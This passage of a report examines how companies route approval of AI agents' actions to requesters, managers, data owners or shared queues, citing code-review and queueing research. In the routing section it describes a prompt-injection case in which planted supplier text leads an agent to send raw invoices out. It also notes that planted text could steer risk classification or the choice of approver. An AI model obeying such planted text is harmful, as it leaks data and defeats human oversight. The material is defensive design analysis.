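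The reported rule, whether or not Amazon adopted it, would choose approvers for their technical knowledge. A senior engineer can read a code change and might remember that the wiki page is out of date. A line manager who spends the day on budgets and hiring may not have written code for years, but is more likely to know whether the change is worth making. The directory is less useful for finding the right engineer because, even if it lists job titles, "senior engineer" doesn't show which systems someone understands.

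Critics worried about the workload. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argued that the sign-offs would add to the work of a much smaller staff, and quoted an employee who already found the general workload "untenable". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described senior engineers moving from building software to reviewing code written by AI. Both reported the rule as fact, but Amazon says it doesn't exist. Amazon also disputes that job cuts caused more outages.

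The objection is still a good one for any company considering such a rule, and it applies to line managers as well. According to Roytburg, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly those of middle managers. If a company removes managers and then sends agents' actions to the remaining ones for approval, each has more employees to track and more requests to answer.

### How many requests can one manager read?

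Suppose a manager has 12 employees, and each employee's agent sends 15 requests a day. Reviewing all 180 requests at two minutes each takes six hours, which leaves two hours of an eight-hour day for the rest of the manager's job.

In two minutes, a manager can read a summary and perhaps send a question, but can't find the compensation clause in a customer's contract. At ten minutes each, the 180 requests would take 30 hours. A manager who spent eight seconds on each, as the students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment did, would finish in about 25 minutes. Most managers would probably spend much closer to eight seconds than ten minutes on each request.

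These figures are invented, but a company can replace them with its own. Agents can prepare actions much faster than employees could by hand, so the company should expect the manager to receive more requests without having more time to review them.

Managers could approve whole tasks instead of individual tool calls. If each of the 12 employees brought one task a day and the manager spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take two hours a day. The marketing manager would approve the clean-up once, before the agent started, and somebody who understood billing would check the merge. A sales manager could set a monthly limit on customer credits and review only the requests that exceeded it. Both arrangements use what managers know about priorities and money but leave the technical check to somebody else.

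### When the manager is away

The manager field points to one person, who will sometimes be ill or on holiday. The company then needs a stand-in, and whom it chooses affects how much the approval is worth.

*Why do access packages with a manager + fallback approver send notifications* (Insta_Graham, 2026), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a company that sends employees' access requests to their managers and names someone with a stake in the requested resource as the fallback. Both received an email about each request, but only the manager could see it in the approval system, while the fallback found an empty list. The writer didn't know whether this was a fault, a setting or the intended design. Before a manager goes on leave, a company should test whether the fallback can see and approve requests.

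Even when such a fallback works, the stand-in knows different things from the manager. The manager might refuse a request because the project is over budget, while the person responsible for the resource might approve it because it is technically harmless. The outcome could then depend on whether the manager was on holiday when the request arrived. Sending the request to the manager's own manager would keep the decision focused on budgets and priorities, but that person oversees more teams and probably knows less about the task.

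Managers may also delegate approvals to someone on their team. A deputy who works with the employee every day may judge the request better than the manager. But if the deputy's own agent proposes an action, the software could send the request to the deputy, who would be approving their own agent's work. To prevent this, the software has to check whether the requester is the person who will actually answer, not the manager listed in the directory. The company should also decide whether the deputy can commit as much money as the manager.

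### The manager may want the same result

A requester can't punish their manager for saying no, but the manager may still have a stake in the result. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's renewals benefits from the €9,000 credit almost as much as the salesperson does. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, found that people deciding on access rules similarly leaned towards business or security interests depending on their position.

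The manager may even have given the original order. If the marketing manager told the employee to remove every duplicate before Friday's mailing, the manager has the same deadline and may share the employee's mistaken belief about what counts as a duplicate. The software would record a requester and an approver, but neither would have much reason to question the merge.

The marketing manager has a good reason to check a request that could waste €500 of the marketing budget. But if the merge disrupts billing, another department has to fix it, and the manager may not hear about it.

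## What can the owner of the data or system judge?

If the merge disrupts billing, the people who run the customer database will probably hear about it before the marketing manager does. They know which departments rely on the records, they will have to repair the damage, and the company has already given them authority over the data. These are good reasons to ask the resource owner, but several people can count as the owner, and they know different things.

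### Business owners and technical administrators

The UK government's *Data ownership model* (2026) divides responsibility for data among three roles. Data owners are senior people who each answer for a set of data and approve changes to it, but they "do not need a granular understanding of the data". Data stewards know the business area and its rules, and look after the data from day to day. Data custodians know the system that stores the data and assess the impact of changes to it.

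The business owner has the authority to approve a merge of two customer records but may not know what the merge does. They can decide whether marketing may use customer records for a mailing, and how much disruption is acceptable. The technical administrator can say whether unpaid invoices move to the surviving record or stay behind, but can't accept the risk on the company's behalf.

A business owner who always follows the administrator's advice has handed the administrator real authority over the decision. That is less worrying than always following the requester's advice, because the administrator didn't propose the merge and gains nothing from it. The UK government's *Guidance on the information asset owner role*, which covers a closely related job, lets owners delegate operational work but not accountability. By the same principle, a steward could answer routine requests while the owner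 stayed accountable for the decisions.

Companies should check what each product means by "owner". For the accounts that AI agents use, Microsoft calls the technical administrator the "owner" and the person accountable for the agent's purpose the "sponsor". The UK guidance uses "owner" for the accountable person. A rule that sends requests to "the owner" could therefore send them to an engineer in one system and an executive in another.

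### How an owner could find the 310 invoices

Suppose the billing system files each invoice under a customer record number, and merging two records retires one of their numbers. A steward who knows this would ask what is filed under the numbers about to be retired. The custodian could compare the 4,200 record numbers with the list of unpaid invoices and find 310 matches. The steward might open 20 of those records and discover that several belong to branches that pay separately.

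The head of customer data could then hold back every group of duplicates that included one of the 310 and let the rest go ahead.

None of this is difficult, but an owner who remembered approving a similar clean-up last month could easily skip it. After finding the problem once, the owner should have a developer add the invoice search to every merge request.

### How software finds the owner

On GitHub, a team can list owners in a file called CODEOWNERS. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that each line pairs a pattern of file names or folders with the people or teams responsible. One line might assign everything in the "billing" folder to the billing team. When someone opens a pull request that changes a file in that folder, GitHub asks the team to review it. Administrators can also block the merge until an owner approves.

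If several lines in a CODEOWNERS file match the same path, GitHub uses the last one, so a general rule at the bottom can override every specific rule above it. Owners must have permission to change the code. The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too, because otherwise somebody could change who has to approve their own work.

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found valid CODEOWNERS files in 645 of the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those files, 244 had only one rule, which assigned everything to the same owner or group. Such a rule lets GitHub request a review, but does not direct billing code to the person who understands billing.

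A company may keep a catalogue, a searchable list of its tables and other data with an owner for each. Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing data, lets employees request access to data through its catalogue. According to Databricks' *Configure access request destinations*, the software sends the request to the address set for the table or, if there isn't one, emails the table's owner. If the owner is a group or a service account, it searches the larger collections that contain the table, then tries a company-set default.

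Whole systems can also have named owners. *RMF Resources for New System Owners*, from the US standards agency NIST, refers new owners to a written list of their responsibilities.

### Approving access and approving one action

In Databricks, a user requests a right, such as permission to read a table, and the owner who grants it does not hear about each later use. If the head of customer data gave the sales analyst permission to merge records last year, they did so without seeing the list of 4,200 records, which did not exist yet. If the company treats that permission as approval of the agent's merge, nobody has reviewed the merge itself.

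Google Cloud's *About governance workflows* separates the two decisions. Employees can request access to data, and the system grants the necessary permissions if an approver agrees. They can also propose particular changes to the catalogue's descriptions of the data. An automated agent can propose these changes in batches, and an approver can edit a batch before accepting it. This process covers only descriptions and links, but a request to merge records could work similarly, with the owner removing the doubtful records and approving the rest.

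Customer records would need a further safeguard. In Google's catalogue, a pending request stays valid even if somebody changes the entry, and the most recently approved change overwrites earlier ones. An owner who approved a merge on Thursday from a list the agent drew up on Monday could wipe out corrections staff made on Wednesday. Before running the merge, the software should check whether any records have changed since the agent prepared it and, if they have, ask the owner to approve the merge again.

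### Does familiarity make people better reviewers?

The most detailed evidence comes from code review. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, examined which reviewers at Microsoft made the most useful comments. In interviews, seven developers rated 145 comments that colleagues had made on their code. The researchers then classified another 844 by hand and used both sets to build a program to identify useful comments. The program relied most on whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment. In tests, about 89% of the comments it labelled useful were useful.

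Finally, they ran the program on about 1.5 million comments from five projects, including Bing and Office. Depending on the project, 32% to 37% of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off. Whether the reviewer had changed the file before made less difference. It raised the share from 60% to 71% in Bing, but only from 62% to 63% in Exchange, Microsoft's email server.

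Comments from reviewers on the code author's own team were no more likely to be useful than comments from reviewers on other teams. The widest gap was in Visual Studio, where 66.0% of comments from teammates were useful, compared with 69.1% from outsiders. This is encouraging for companies that want to send requests to another department, but the study covered only software review.

How useful a programmer finds a reviewer's comments is an imperfect measure of how well that reviewer would approve an action. Bosu and colleagues counted remarks about indentation and typing errors as useful, but not questions asked only to understand the code. First-time reviewers probably ask more of those questions, which may explain part of the gap. But somebody needs to ask a newcomer's question like "Does billing use these record numbers?" before the merge.

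*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Czerwonka and colleagues in which only 15% of code reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects. That figure doesn't account for any harmful changes that reviewers approved without comment.

Later studies differ on whether familiarity with a particular file makes review comments more useful. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) also found that people who had written or reviewed a file before made more useful comments on it. *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023) studied open-source developers. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), that study found that general coding experience helped most, while experience with the specific file had no significant effect.

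The same 2024 paper describes a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues that looked at defects instead of comments. Parts of a program were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked experience of both writing and reviewing the code. Defects are closer to what a company needs to know about, though code that few people understand may also be harder to write correctly. There is also some evidence for asking an outsider to review. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) cites Cohen's finding that programmers reviewing their own code catch only about half the defects an external reviewer would have found.

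Approving an agent's action is somewhat like reviewing code, but a code reviewer can read the lines that will change and ask for a new version. The owner of a customer database may see only a list of record numbers, and the damage may appear in a different system. Familiarity probably still helps, since knowing that billing depends on those numbers is much like knowing which programs depend on a piece of code. But these studies did not plant harmful actions and count how many the owners blocked, so there is no catch rate for owners to compare with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

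Being listed as an owner doesn't guarantee familiarity with the code either. Lulla and colleagues found that 79% of the individual owners in their data were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. Some may know the code from reviewing it, and projects may deliberately separate writing code from responsibility for it. Owners also merged only 19% to 23% of the changes that touched a file with an owner, depending on how much of the project had owners. The researchers could not tell which projects required an owner's approval, so these figures do not show how often people broke that rule.

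### When there is no owner, or the wrong one

GitHub and Databricks handle missing owners in opposite ways. On GitHub, anyone with permission to change the code can approve a change to a file that has no owner. GitHub also doesn't assign an owner whose account no longer exists or lacks the right access, so an owner's departure could apparently let any of these people approve changes to the file. In Databricks, employees can't request access at all if the search finds neither an owner nor a default address. Blocking the request is safer for a risky pending action, because the requester will complain and the company will learn that an owner is missing.

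One remedy is to require better records. The UK government's *Data asset management policy in government* requires a named owner for every data asset that a department has identified, and a yearly review of the information about each one. But if an owner leaves soon after a review, the wrong name could stay on record for most of a year.

Another way to identify the owner is to infer it from what people do. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a Facebook system that used machine learning to suggest more suitable owners for code, data tables and other software assets.

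In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search work tickets, code history, activity logs and staff directories for the people connected with a cloud resource, such as a server or database. The organisation in the study didn't use standard owner labels. Their system named at least one person whose connection the records confirmed for 99 of 100 resources, compared with 89 for a general-purpose agent with no preparation. For resources with no named owner, their system found 117 of the 123 people known to work directly on them, and the general-purpose agent found 47.

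Researchers at Sola Security, a security company, got these results from one organisation. The 123 people include only those whom at least one of the two systems found, so there may have been others. For approvals, the bigger limitation is that working on a resource does not give somebody authority over it. The search is a good way to suggest a name, but someone in charge should confirm it.

### When the owner doesn't know what the action is for

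The head of customer data may know the database well but know nothing about the mailing. Databricks can pass on a comment from the requester, but its sample comment, "I need access to run queries on this table", gives no reason for the queries.

In Microsoft's data catalogue, Purview, the people in charge of the data list the purposes for which others may use it, and the requester chooses one, according to *Manage data product access policies*. The company can also require approval from the requester's manager, who is more likely to know whether the stated purpose is true. The data's owners approve requests by default, and the company can appoint a separate "access provider" to set up the permissions, so the owners don't need to know how.

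A purpose chosen from a list is easy to check but leaves out a lot. "Marketing" would cover both sending a mailing and deleting the records of every customer who hasn't ordered for a year. A request to approve an agent's action should therefore also include the employee's original instruction.

### When the owner has nothing to gain

Suppose the merge would save marketing €3,000 in printing and postage but carry a 1 in 50 chance of a mistake that would cost the database team €20,000 to repair. The expected repair cost is €400, so the company's expected gain is €2,600. But the database team would pay for the repair and get none of the savings, so its head has a good reason to refuse the merge and every similar request.

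The *Data ownership model* is meant to prevent this by making owners accountable for getting value from their data as well as protecting it, and by having them help define and measure that value. This could help if the company takes the measurements seriously, but an owner may still expect more blame for one broken billing run than credit for ten successful mailings.

Salesforce's *Smarter Access Governance*, a post about access requests, suggests taking routine decisions away from owners. Salesforce points out that managers and owners interpret security policies differently, and proposes that software approve requests that fit an agreed policy and send doubtful ones to the manager, the owner or both. It gives no figures on how well this works. An owner who helps write the policy can make it as cautious as their own decisions.

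Companies could also require an owner who refuses an action to say what would change that answer. For example, marketing can act on "leave out customers with unpaid invoices" but not on "too risky". If the two departments still disagree, someone responsible for both should decide, because that person has to consider both the savings and the repair.

### One action, three owners

The merge may affect more than the customer database. Suppose the billing and customer-support systems use the same record numbers, and each system has its own owner. The head of customer data can judge the effect on the database but may have to guess at the effects on billing and support.

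If a line in GitHub's CODEOWNERS file names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so listing all three owners does not ensure that all three approve. A company that listed the customer data and billing owners on the same line, hoping both would have to approve, would let either approve alone.

Purview combines requirements instead. If the rule for a type of data requires a manager's approval, that requirement applies to every collection marked as containing such data, in addition to the collection's own rules. A company could similarly require the billing team's approval for any action that changes the record of a customer with an unpaid invoice, whichever system the agent uses.

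Getting three approvals takes longer than getting one. If each owner independently answers on the same day 80% of the time, all three will do so about 51% of the time (0.8³). For data that several organisations share, the UK guidance recommends one primary owner, with a local owner in each organisation that uses it. If departments followed the same model, the head of customer data could decide on the merge after consulting the owners in billing and support. The requester would get a single answer, but billing's objection would affect the decision only if the head of customer data asked for it and took it seriously.

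Splitting the merge into three actions, each with its own approver, would be worse. Google Cloud marks a batch of catalogue changes as approved if at least one of them succeeds, which does little harm when the changes are descriptions. But if the software merged the records in the customer database after the billing approver had refused, unpaid invoices would be filed under customer numbers that no longer existed. The software should make the changes in all three systems or in none.

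## What changes when approvals go to a shared queue?

A company that names a single approver for each kind of action has to plan for absences, such as when the head of customer data or the one person in billing who understands merges is on holiday. It can avoid some of that planning by sending requests to a group and letting an available member decide.

### Four ways to run a queue

Under the simplest rule, anyone in the group may decide. In HappyFox's help-desk software, AI agents suggest updates to support tickets, such as a translation. In "Supervised Mode", the default for new agents, the suggestion appears on the ticket, and anyone with permission to reply to that ticket can approve or cancel it. A list called "Waiting for Approvals" collects the tickets that need a decision, and each approved update shows who approved it.

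Support staff already have permission to reply to customers, so if that permission also lets them approve the agent's actions, the company doesn't have to appoint approvers. This is reasonable for a translation, but it would be too loose for an agent that issued refunds, because everyone who could write to a customer could also approve a refund.

Other products let the person who builds the workflow choose the group. Airia, a platform for building agents, notifies every approver in the chosen group. In Power Automate, Microsoft's software for automating workflows, one member's answer counts as the whole group's answer. According to Microsoft, a request sent to two groups under the rule "Everyone must respond" needs only one person from each. Power Automate sends Teams notifications only to individually named approvers, so a member who rarely reads the group's email could easily miss a request.

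Some companies may prefer that a reviewer claim a request before deciding. UiPath's *Escalations*, a guide to its agent-building software, describes an option that offers a request to every member of a group until one claims it. Claiming keeps two reviewers from checking the same merge and gives the requester someone to contact. But a reviewer can claim a request and forget it, so the company needs a rule for when a claimed request returns to the queue.

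The software can also assign each request to a member. UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) list two ways of doing this, which the company added to its dedicated cloud service in August. "Round Robin" gives requests to members in turn, while "Workload" gives each one to the member with the fewest pending tasks. Unlike Round Robin, Workload will usually send the most new requests to a reviewer who approves everything after eight seconds, because that reviewer will have the fewest pending tasks.

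The strictest rule is that every member must agree. Microsoft's *Get started with approvals* describes an "Everyone must approve" option, which makes the workflow wait until all approvers have answered or one has refused. Because a group counts as one approver, a builder who wants all five members of a team to agree has to list them individually. Any one of them can then stop a harmful action, but a harmless action may also have to wait for someone who is away.

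### General and specialist queues

A general queue takes requests of every kind, while a specialist queue takes only those a particular team understands. A finance queue might receive requests for credits, refunds and changes to suppliers' bank details, and a security queue might receive requests for new access rights.

A finance reviewer looking at the €9,000 credit probably knows that the company caps credits at €5,000 and where to find the customer's contract. A general reviewer would have to look up both. Familiarity seems to help code reviewers too. This favours specialist queues, at least for actions that take expertise to judge.

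Neither reviewer knows why the salesperson wants the credit. A manager or resource owner might not know at first either, but would learn about a team's projects by answering its requests week after week. In a queue, a different person may answer each time. To give reviewers more context, the company can attach the requester's original instruction and send later requests from the same task to the same reviewer.

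Belonging to a queue shouldn't determine how much a reviewer may approve. If a junior clerk and the finance director both take requests from the finance queue, and the software gives their approvals equal weight, the clerk has the director's spending authority. The software needs a limit for each member, and should offer the €9,000 credit only to people who may approve that much.

### What a company gains

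With a queue, one person's holiday doesn't stop all approvals, provided the remaining reviewers can handle the work.

Requesters also usually can't choose who answers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that programmers who pick their own reviewers may keep choosing the same people, or assign themselves, to avoid a rigorous review. A queue makes this harder, but requesters sometimes belong to the group that handles the queue. If a finance employee's agent sends a credit to the finance queue, the software must stop that employee from approving it.

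A queue can make decisions more consistent too. A finance team that sees every credit can apply the €5,000 cap equally to all salespeople, and may notice that three of them have credited the same customer this month, whereas three separate managers would each see only one credit. But team members can still disagree, and a salesperson could resubmit a refused credit in the hope of a more generous reviewer. To prevent this, the software could show reviewers earlier refusals or return the request to whoever refused it.

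### Who answers when anyone could?

People tend not to act when others could, which psychologists call the "bystander effect." In a shared queue, every reviewer can see a pending customer-record merge and assume that somebody else will take it.

*The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that between 16% and 66% of proposed code changes had at least one invited reviewer who did not respond. The more people a programmer invited, the more failed to respond. This fits the bystander effect but doesn't prove it. If every reviewer ignored one invitation in five regardless of who else was invited, the chance that at least one would not respond would be 36% with two reviewers and 67% with five. Some reviewers may also not have responded because a colleague had already done the review.

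Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested the effect more directly at Meta, where programmers can ask a whole team to review a code change. In spring 2023 they randomly split 12,500 programmers into two equal groups. In one group, a change sent only to a team stayed with the team. In the other, the software also assigned it to one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. Assigning a person cut the time in review by 11.6%, counting waiting and reviewing but not the time the programmer spent reworking the code.

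One developer at Meta worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews. The researchers checked changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those took.

Two earlier experiments at Meta make the bystander explanation more plausible. In 2022, Meta tested better reviewer suggestions on 82,000 code changes. The top three suggestions included someone who took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%, but reviews took about as long as before. In early 2023, it moved less busy reviewers up the list for half of 28,000 programmers. This didn't significantly change review times either, partly because programmers skipped people who were free but unsuitable. Reviews became faster only when the software named a person for work that had previously been assigned to a team.

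However, the software named somebody it had ranked highly, and it never named a team member without regard to rank for comparison. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of naming someone from the effect of choosing well.

The experiment is good evidence that naming a reviewer gets an answer sooner, but Rigby and colleagues did not measure whether the named reviewers found more defects. They did track how long reviewers spent looking at each change, in case people started approving without reading, and found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, though a reviewer can look at a change for three minutes and still miss the problem.

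A company copying Meta's method should also check how the software ranks people. Meta's ranking depended most on how long a candidate had spent viewing the author's earlier changes and how many reviews the candidate had been given. Having edited the same files counted for much less. A similar ranking for agents' actions would tend to pick the requester's regular reviewers, so approvals would lose some of the independence that a queue offers.

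### Hard requests may wait longest

Reviewers who can choose from a list may take the easy requests first. *Task Selection and Workload* examined how people choose tasks as their workloads grow, in a laboratory and a hospital emergency room over two years (Government Executive, 2017). People worked faster as workloads grew, partly by choosing tasks they could finish quickly. Doctors who increasingly preferred simple cases became less productive over time, which the researchers attributed to missed chances to learn.

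Francesca Gino is one of the study's four authors. Other researchers have challenged her data in several other papers, though she denies fabricating any. Many Co-Authors, a project that asks her collaborators who collected the data for their joint work, includes this study. The behaviour the study describes is easy to believe, but it would be a mistake to rely much on this study alone.

In a general queue, a reviewer could answer 20 password resets in the time it takes to check the merge. Doing the resets first lowers the average wait, because 20 people get an answer early and only one waits longer. A company that watches only the average would think the queue was improving while the riskiest request was still waiting. It can prevent this by having the software assign requests or having reviewers take the oldest one first.

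### How long do requests wait?

Suppose two reviewers share a queue and each take three minutes on average to check a request. Each can handle 20 an hour, so together they can handle 40. Requests arrive at random, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Mathematicians call this an M/M/2 queue. The two Ms stand for the random arrivals and review times, and the 2 stands for the number of reviewers.

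Let *s* be the average review time and *ρ* (rho) the share of the reviewers' capacity that the requests use. The average wait before a review starts is

*s* × *ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²)

At 30 requests an hour, *ρ* is 30/40, or 0.75. Squaring that gives 0.5625, so the average wait is 3 × 0.5625/0.4375, or about 4 minutes. At 36 an hour, *ρ* is 0.9 and its square is 0.81, so the wait is 3 × 0.81/0.19, or about 13 minutes.

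Increasing requests by 20%, from 30 to 36 an hour, more than tripled the wait. At 30 an hour, the reviewers are free a quarter of the time, which lets them catch up after a busy spell. At 36, they are free only a tenth of the time, so a backlog lasts much longer. At 40 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

The company can shorten the wait by adding a reviewer or by spending less time on each request:

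| Requests per hour | Reviewers | Average review time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 3 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 36 | 2 | 3 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| 36 | 2 | 2.5 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 36 | 2 | 2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 36 | 3 | 3 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

The waits would probably be longer in practice, because agents' requests often come in bursts. A scheduled clean-up might produce 50 at nine in the morning. If one of the two reviewers goes to lunch while 36 requests an hour are arriving, the other falls behind by 16 an hour. If every review took ten minutes, as finding a compensation clause might, 30 requests an hour would need more than five reviewers.

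By the same arithmetic, splitting the 36 requests into two specialist queues of 18, one for each reviewer, raises the average wait from 13 minutes to 27, because one reviewer may be idle while the other has a backlog. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) describe the advantage of a combined queue as well established when the workers and jobs are identical. Finance and security reviewers are not identical, though, and if specialising let each of them finish a request in two minutes instead of three, the average wait in the separate queues would be 3 minutes.

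People may also work differently when they have their own queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used an emergency department's patient records from 2007 to 2010. Giving each doctor a separate queue was associated with a 9% shorter average wait and a 17% shorter average stay than a shared queue. Treating patients is very different from approving refunds, but the result is a reason to test a shared queue before assuming it will be faster.

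### Why a long list may get less scrutiny

By the formula above, reviewers who receive 36 requests an hour have about eight waiting at any time, compared with two at 30 an hour. They can't easily hire a third reviewer, but they can read faster. Taking 30 seconds off each review cuts the wait from 13 minutes to about 3. Everyone waiting will notice the improvement, but the reviewers will have skipped some checks to achieve it, and that may go unnoticed.

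Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically why even a sensible reviewer might do this. Their reviewer glances at each piece of AI-generated work, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance is above

*θ* / (*κK*)

Here *θ* (theta) is the loss from the delay that one more unit of review time causes for the rest of the queue, *κ* (kappa) is how effectively the reviewer checks, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. A busier queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer approves more work without examining it and spends less time on the rest.

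In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky work becomes more common. The resulting errors create more repair work, which makes the queue busier and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer now approves work with a 30% chance of being wrong without checking it, even though more work needs checking. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not observe real reviewers.

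The formula also suggests why a general queue could be riskier. If a generalist's checking is half as effective as a specialist's, the threshold doubles, other things being equal. It doubles again if the reviewer considers only half the damage from an error because another department will repair the rest.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that time pressure leads to more approvals. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed US patent examiners through promotions that left them less time for each application. The examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, the extra patents also seem to include more mistakes, judging by later challenges and by foreign offices' decisions on the same inventions. An examiner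 needs a reason to reject an application, and finding one takes time. An approver who runs out of time before finding the 310 unpaid invoices likewise has no reason to refuse the merge.

This effect adds to the fatigue that repeated prompts cause. A queue does have an advantage over a single overloaded manager, because the company can add people to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should add reviewers, slow the agents or pause the less important ones. For the two reviewers here, a limit of 30 requests an hour would keep the average wait near four minutes without shortening the reviews.

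Reid and colleagues also recommend slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, then comparing the result with what people find when they have enough time. A company could try this with a fake merge that includes unpaid invoices, once on a quiet morning and once when eight other requests are waiting.

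## How can software choose the approver, and when are two needed?

Software can send each pending action to the requester, a manager, an owner or a queue, as long as someone has given it rules for choosing. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to company software, gives each tool a permission policy that determines who approves its use.

To choose a suitable approver, the software has to check what a particular call would do, not just which tool it uses. An agent would use the same merge function for two records of one café as for 4,200 records that the billing department relies on.

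### A routing procedure

The following procedure combines rules that GitHub, Microsoft, ServiceNow and others apply separately. Nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. Identify what the action changes, including other systems that rely on the same data and any money or promise it commits the company to.
2. Find the owner of each thing it changes. If the company has no owner on record, hold the action until somebody names one.
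3. Check whose account the agent will use. If it is the personal login of someone other than the requester, ask that person for consent.
4. Exclude the requester if the action could affect other people's work, exceeds a spending limit or would be hard to undo.
5. Confirm that each remaining candidate has the authority to approve an action of this kind and size, and knows enough to judge it.
6. Name a substitute who passes the same checks. If nobody answers, keep the action blocked.

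The first step is probably the hardest, because a single tool call can look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The software can spot the problem only if it has tracked where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions in a test.

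The company should enforce the fourth step on the server that carries out the approval. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, has a strict mode in which authors can't approve their own work. It enforces this rule outside the approval screen, so a faulty or altered screen can't bypass it.

For the fifth step, software can compare a candidate's spending limit with the size of the action, but its list of who may decide can be wrong. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an invented company that uses an agent to pre-approve discounts. The agent follows the list and blocks a new regional director. It cannot detect that staff rely on somebody else, who has no authority in the system. The company would have to give that person a spending limit or have an authorised approver consult them.

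An approver's knowledge is harder to check. The software could look for people who have handled similar changes in the past year, but someone who understands the system should confirm the names. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on who checks the effects of agents' actions instead of leaving this to individual habit. Only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited those actions. Without a log, a company can't tell whether its approval requests are reaching the right people.

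### Two requests, two routes

In the merge example, the software finds the 310 records with unpaid invoices, so both the head of customer data and the person responsible for billing own the action. The sales analyst must agree to the agent's use of their login. The software doesn't let the marketing employee give the deciding approval because a mistake would harm billing.

Each owner has authority over one side of the merge and knows how that side works, so the software sends the approval request to both. Their substitutes could be a data steward and a colleague in billing, if the company has authorised them to approve bulk merges.

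Suppose the head of customer data then removes every group of duplicates that includes an unpaid invoice. The action has changed, so the software runs the procedure again. It finds no unpaid invoices, so it no longer needs an answer from billing.

Now suppose the same marketing employee asks an agent to shorten the headings in a draft saved in their own folder. Nobody else uses the file, and the employee can restore the earlier version. The employee owns the file, the agent uses the employee's account, and nobody knows better what the headings should say. The employee can approve this edit alone, and no substitute approver is needed because the draft can wait. Many companies would reasonably let the agent make the edit without asking.

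The route would be different if the file were the live template for the company's order confirmations. The agent might use the same editing tool, but a mistake would reach every customer who placed an order.

### How AWS's guidance compares

Under AWS's advice for building agents on its cloud platform, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an agent can read data without approval, while a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers.

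AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses different tiers: low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions do too but with an operator's knowledge, and only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The draft headings would therefore need no reviewer under the AWS page but would need one under the other page, and the merge would wait for approval under both.

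Neither page explains how to choose the reviewer. AWS does say that the confirmation feature built into Bedrock Agents suits applications where the end user is also the approver, while Step Functions, a separate workflow tool, suits companies with dedicated reviewers. A developer who picks the built-in feature because it is easier could introduce self-approval without anyone deciding it was appropriate.

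AWS advises companies to classify risk with fixed rules instead of a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent. Otherwise, somebody could plant text that causes the model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk. The same reasoning applies to routing, because if the agent could choose its approver, planted text could cause it to send the request to somebody likely to say yes.

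AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. Reviewers who can't open the approval system can receive a temporary link, which would help someone in billing who has no login for the customer database. Because the agent's explanation may be wrong, Hossain and colleagues' system builds its summary from recorded events instead.

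If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, AWS suggests notifying secondary reviewers, escalating to management or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Escalating to management could send the merge to a director who has never used the customer database, so the routing procedure requires substitutes to pass the same checks as the original approver.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* gives separate advice on approving changes to the agent itself. It requires only automated tests for a minor change to the agent's instructions. Connecting a new tool also requires review by a colleague. Giving the agent more autonomy or a new category of tool requires approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

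A technical lead and a business owner might approve giving an agent its first tool for changing records. They would decide what the agent may propose in future, but somebody would still have to approve each large merge. Timeout rules also differ between changes to an agent and the agent's pending actions. AWS allows automatic approval of a low-risk change to an agent when an approver doesn't answer. A company that copied this rule for pending actions would let some run without anyone having looked at them.

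### What does a second approver add?

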